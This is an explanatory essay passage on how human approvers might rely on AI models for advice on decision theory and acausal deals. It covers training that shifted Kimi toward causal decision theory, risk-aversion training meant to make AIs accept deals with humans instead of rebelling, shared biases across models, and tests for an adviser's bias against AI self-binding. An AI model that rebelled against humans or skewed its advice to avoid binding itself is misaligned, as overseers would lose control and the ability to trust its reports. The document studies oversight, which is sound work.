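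A high score on rated arguments would mean that a model agrees closely with a small group of experts, and mostly with Emery Cooper, who rated nearly every critique. According to the 2025 paper, models could also do well by picking up on style, because the long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. An approver could reasonably use such a model to find bad arguments in a memo, but she would have less reason to trust it to choose between two good ones.

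### Attitudes that training can move

A model that knows exactly what each theory recommends still has its own leanings. DiGiovanni cites Cooper and coauthors for the claim that these leanings don't correct themselves. The experiment on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how training can shift them without any argument about decision theory.

The researchers had Kimi play a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who defect get nothing. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. For each prompt they sampled 16 attempts, graded each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced the ones that scored above the group's average. Suppose half the attempts cooperate. A cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, so its average payoff is about −0.07. A defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors, so its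 average payoff is about 1.07. Training therefore favours defecting, even though everyone would get 1 if all 16 cooperated and nothing if all 16 defected.

After 70 steps of this, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with one's twin, Kimi never answered yes before training and answered yes 18 times out of 20 afterward.

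A follower of EDT would say training had taught Kimi a bad habit, while a follower of CDT would say Kimi had learned the truth and that the low payoffs came from playing against defectors. The scores can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about which comparison matters. The researchers think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games exactly like these, and they expect the pressure towards CDT to be weaker in more general multi-agent settings.

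Training for an unrelated purpose can have a similar effect. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to dislike gambling with money and other resources, on the theory that cautious AIs would rather accept a modest deal from humans than rebel. After the training, all four models agreed somewhat less with EDT, and three agreed more with CDT. Dhoot and colleagues welcome the shift, because an agent that treats its choice as evidence of what its many copies will choose may expect their separate gambles to average out and become less cautious. An approver who relied on a model trained this way would get slightly different advice about acausal deals, for reasons unrelated to those deals.

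An approver who consults several models may not cancel out such quirks, because the models tend to agree. When the Kimi researchers asked which theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. An informal forum test, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, found the major models unanimous on Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and a third puzzle about probability. One explanation it offers is that the models learned from the same kinds of people, those who write about decision theory online.

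Suppose an approver has no opinion on a yes-or-no question and asks three advisers, each of whom she thinks has a 70% chance of being right. If all three give the same answer, she should be about 93% confident in it when they reached it independently, but only 70% confident when they all took it from the same essays. An adviser's certainty about FDT is especially weak evidence because so few academic philosophers accept the theory.

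### Proofs and judgment

AI systems have recently proved theorems that had been open for decades, and a computer can check such proofs line by line. Their record is worse where answers can't be checked this way. Cooper and colleagues cite an early 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that AI agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts but were exceptionally strong where progress was easy to verify. AI systems' poor reasoning about safe Pareto improvements fits this pattern. DiGiovanni expects this to limit how much research people can hand over to AI, because someone has to identify which tasks an AI does reliably when its answers are slow to check.

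An approver can use this difference by asking for conclusions in a form she can check. The claim that the weighted sum favours a deal depends on a dozen judgments, but an AI can prove mathematically that the sum favours the deal whenever the correlation is above 4% and the credence in CDT is below 90%. Someone still has to judge whether the correlation is above 4%, and everyone can now see that this is the judgment that matters.

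An adviser's analysis might also be biased by the subject of the request, for example against an AI binding itself. To test for this, an approver could submit each case twice, once as it stands and once disguised as a puzzle about two farmers with the same payoffs and probabilities. If the two analyses differ, something other than the decision theory has affected at least one of them. This test would catch careless arithmetic and missing objections, but not a bias that the model had in both versions.

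### The overseer's manual

The Center on Long-Term Risk has done internal work on an "overseer's manual" meant to prepare human overseers to prevent high-stakes mistakes in acausal trade. In 2025 it wrote shorter versions for its collaborators, including a post on ways in which people might want AIs to be "wiser" before they make such decisions. The Center's account of the year gives the manual's purpose but no procedure that an approver could follow.

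The simplest instruction such a manual could give AIs is to be careful with difficult questions of decision theory and to consult a human before settling them. This would be easy to follow and would prevent some hasty commitments, but it would also send the hardest requests to a person who might never have encountered the smoking lesion problem.

Training would help approvers with part of the job. A few days of practice on questions with known answers could teach them to tell a correlation from a high match rate, or to notice when a memo has used different facts for different theories. Practice can't teach them what credence to give EDT in the same way, because that question has no known answer, and whoever designs the course will have views about Newcomb's problem too.
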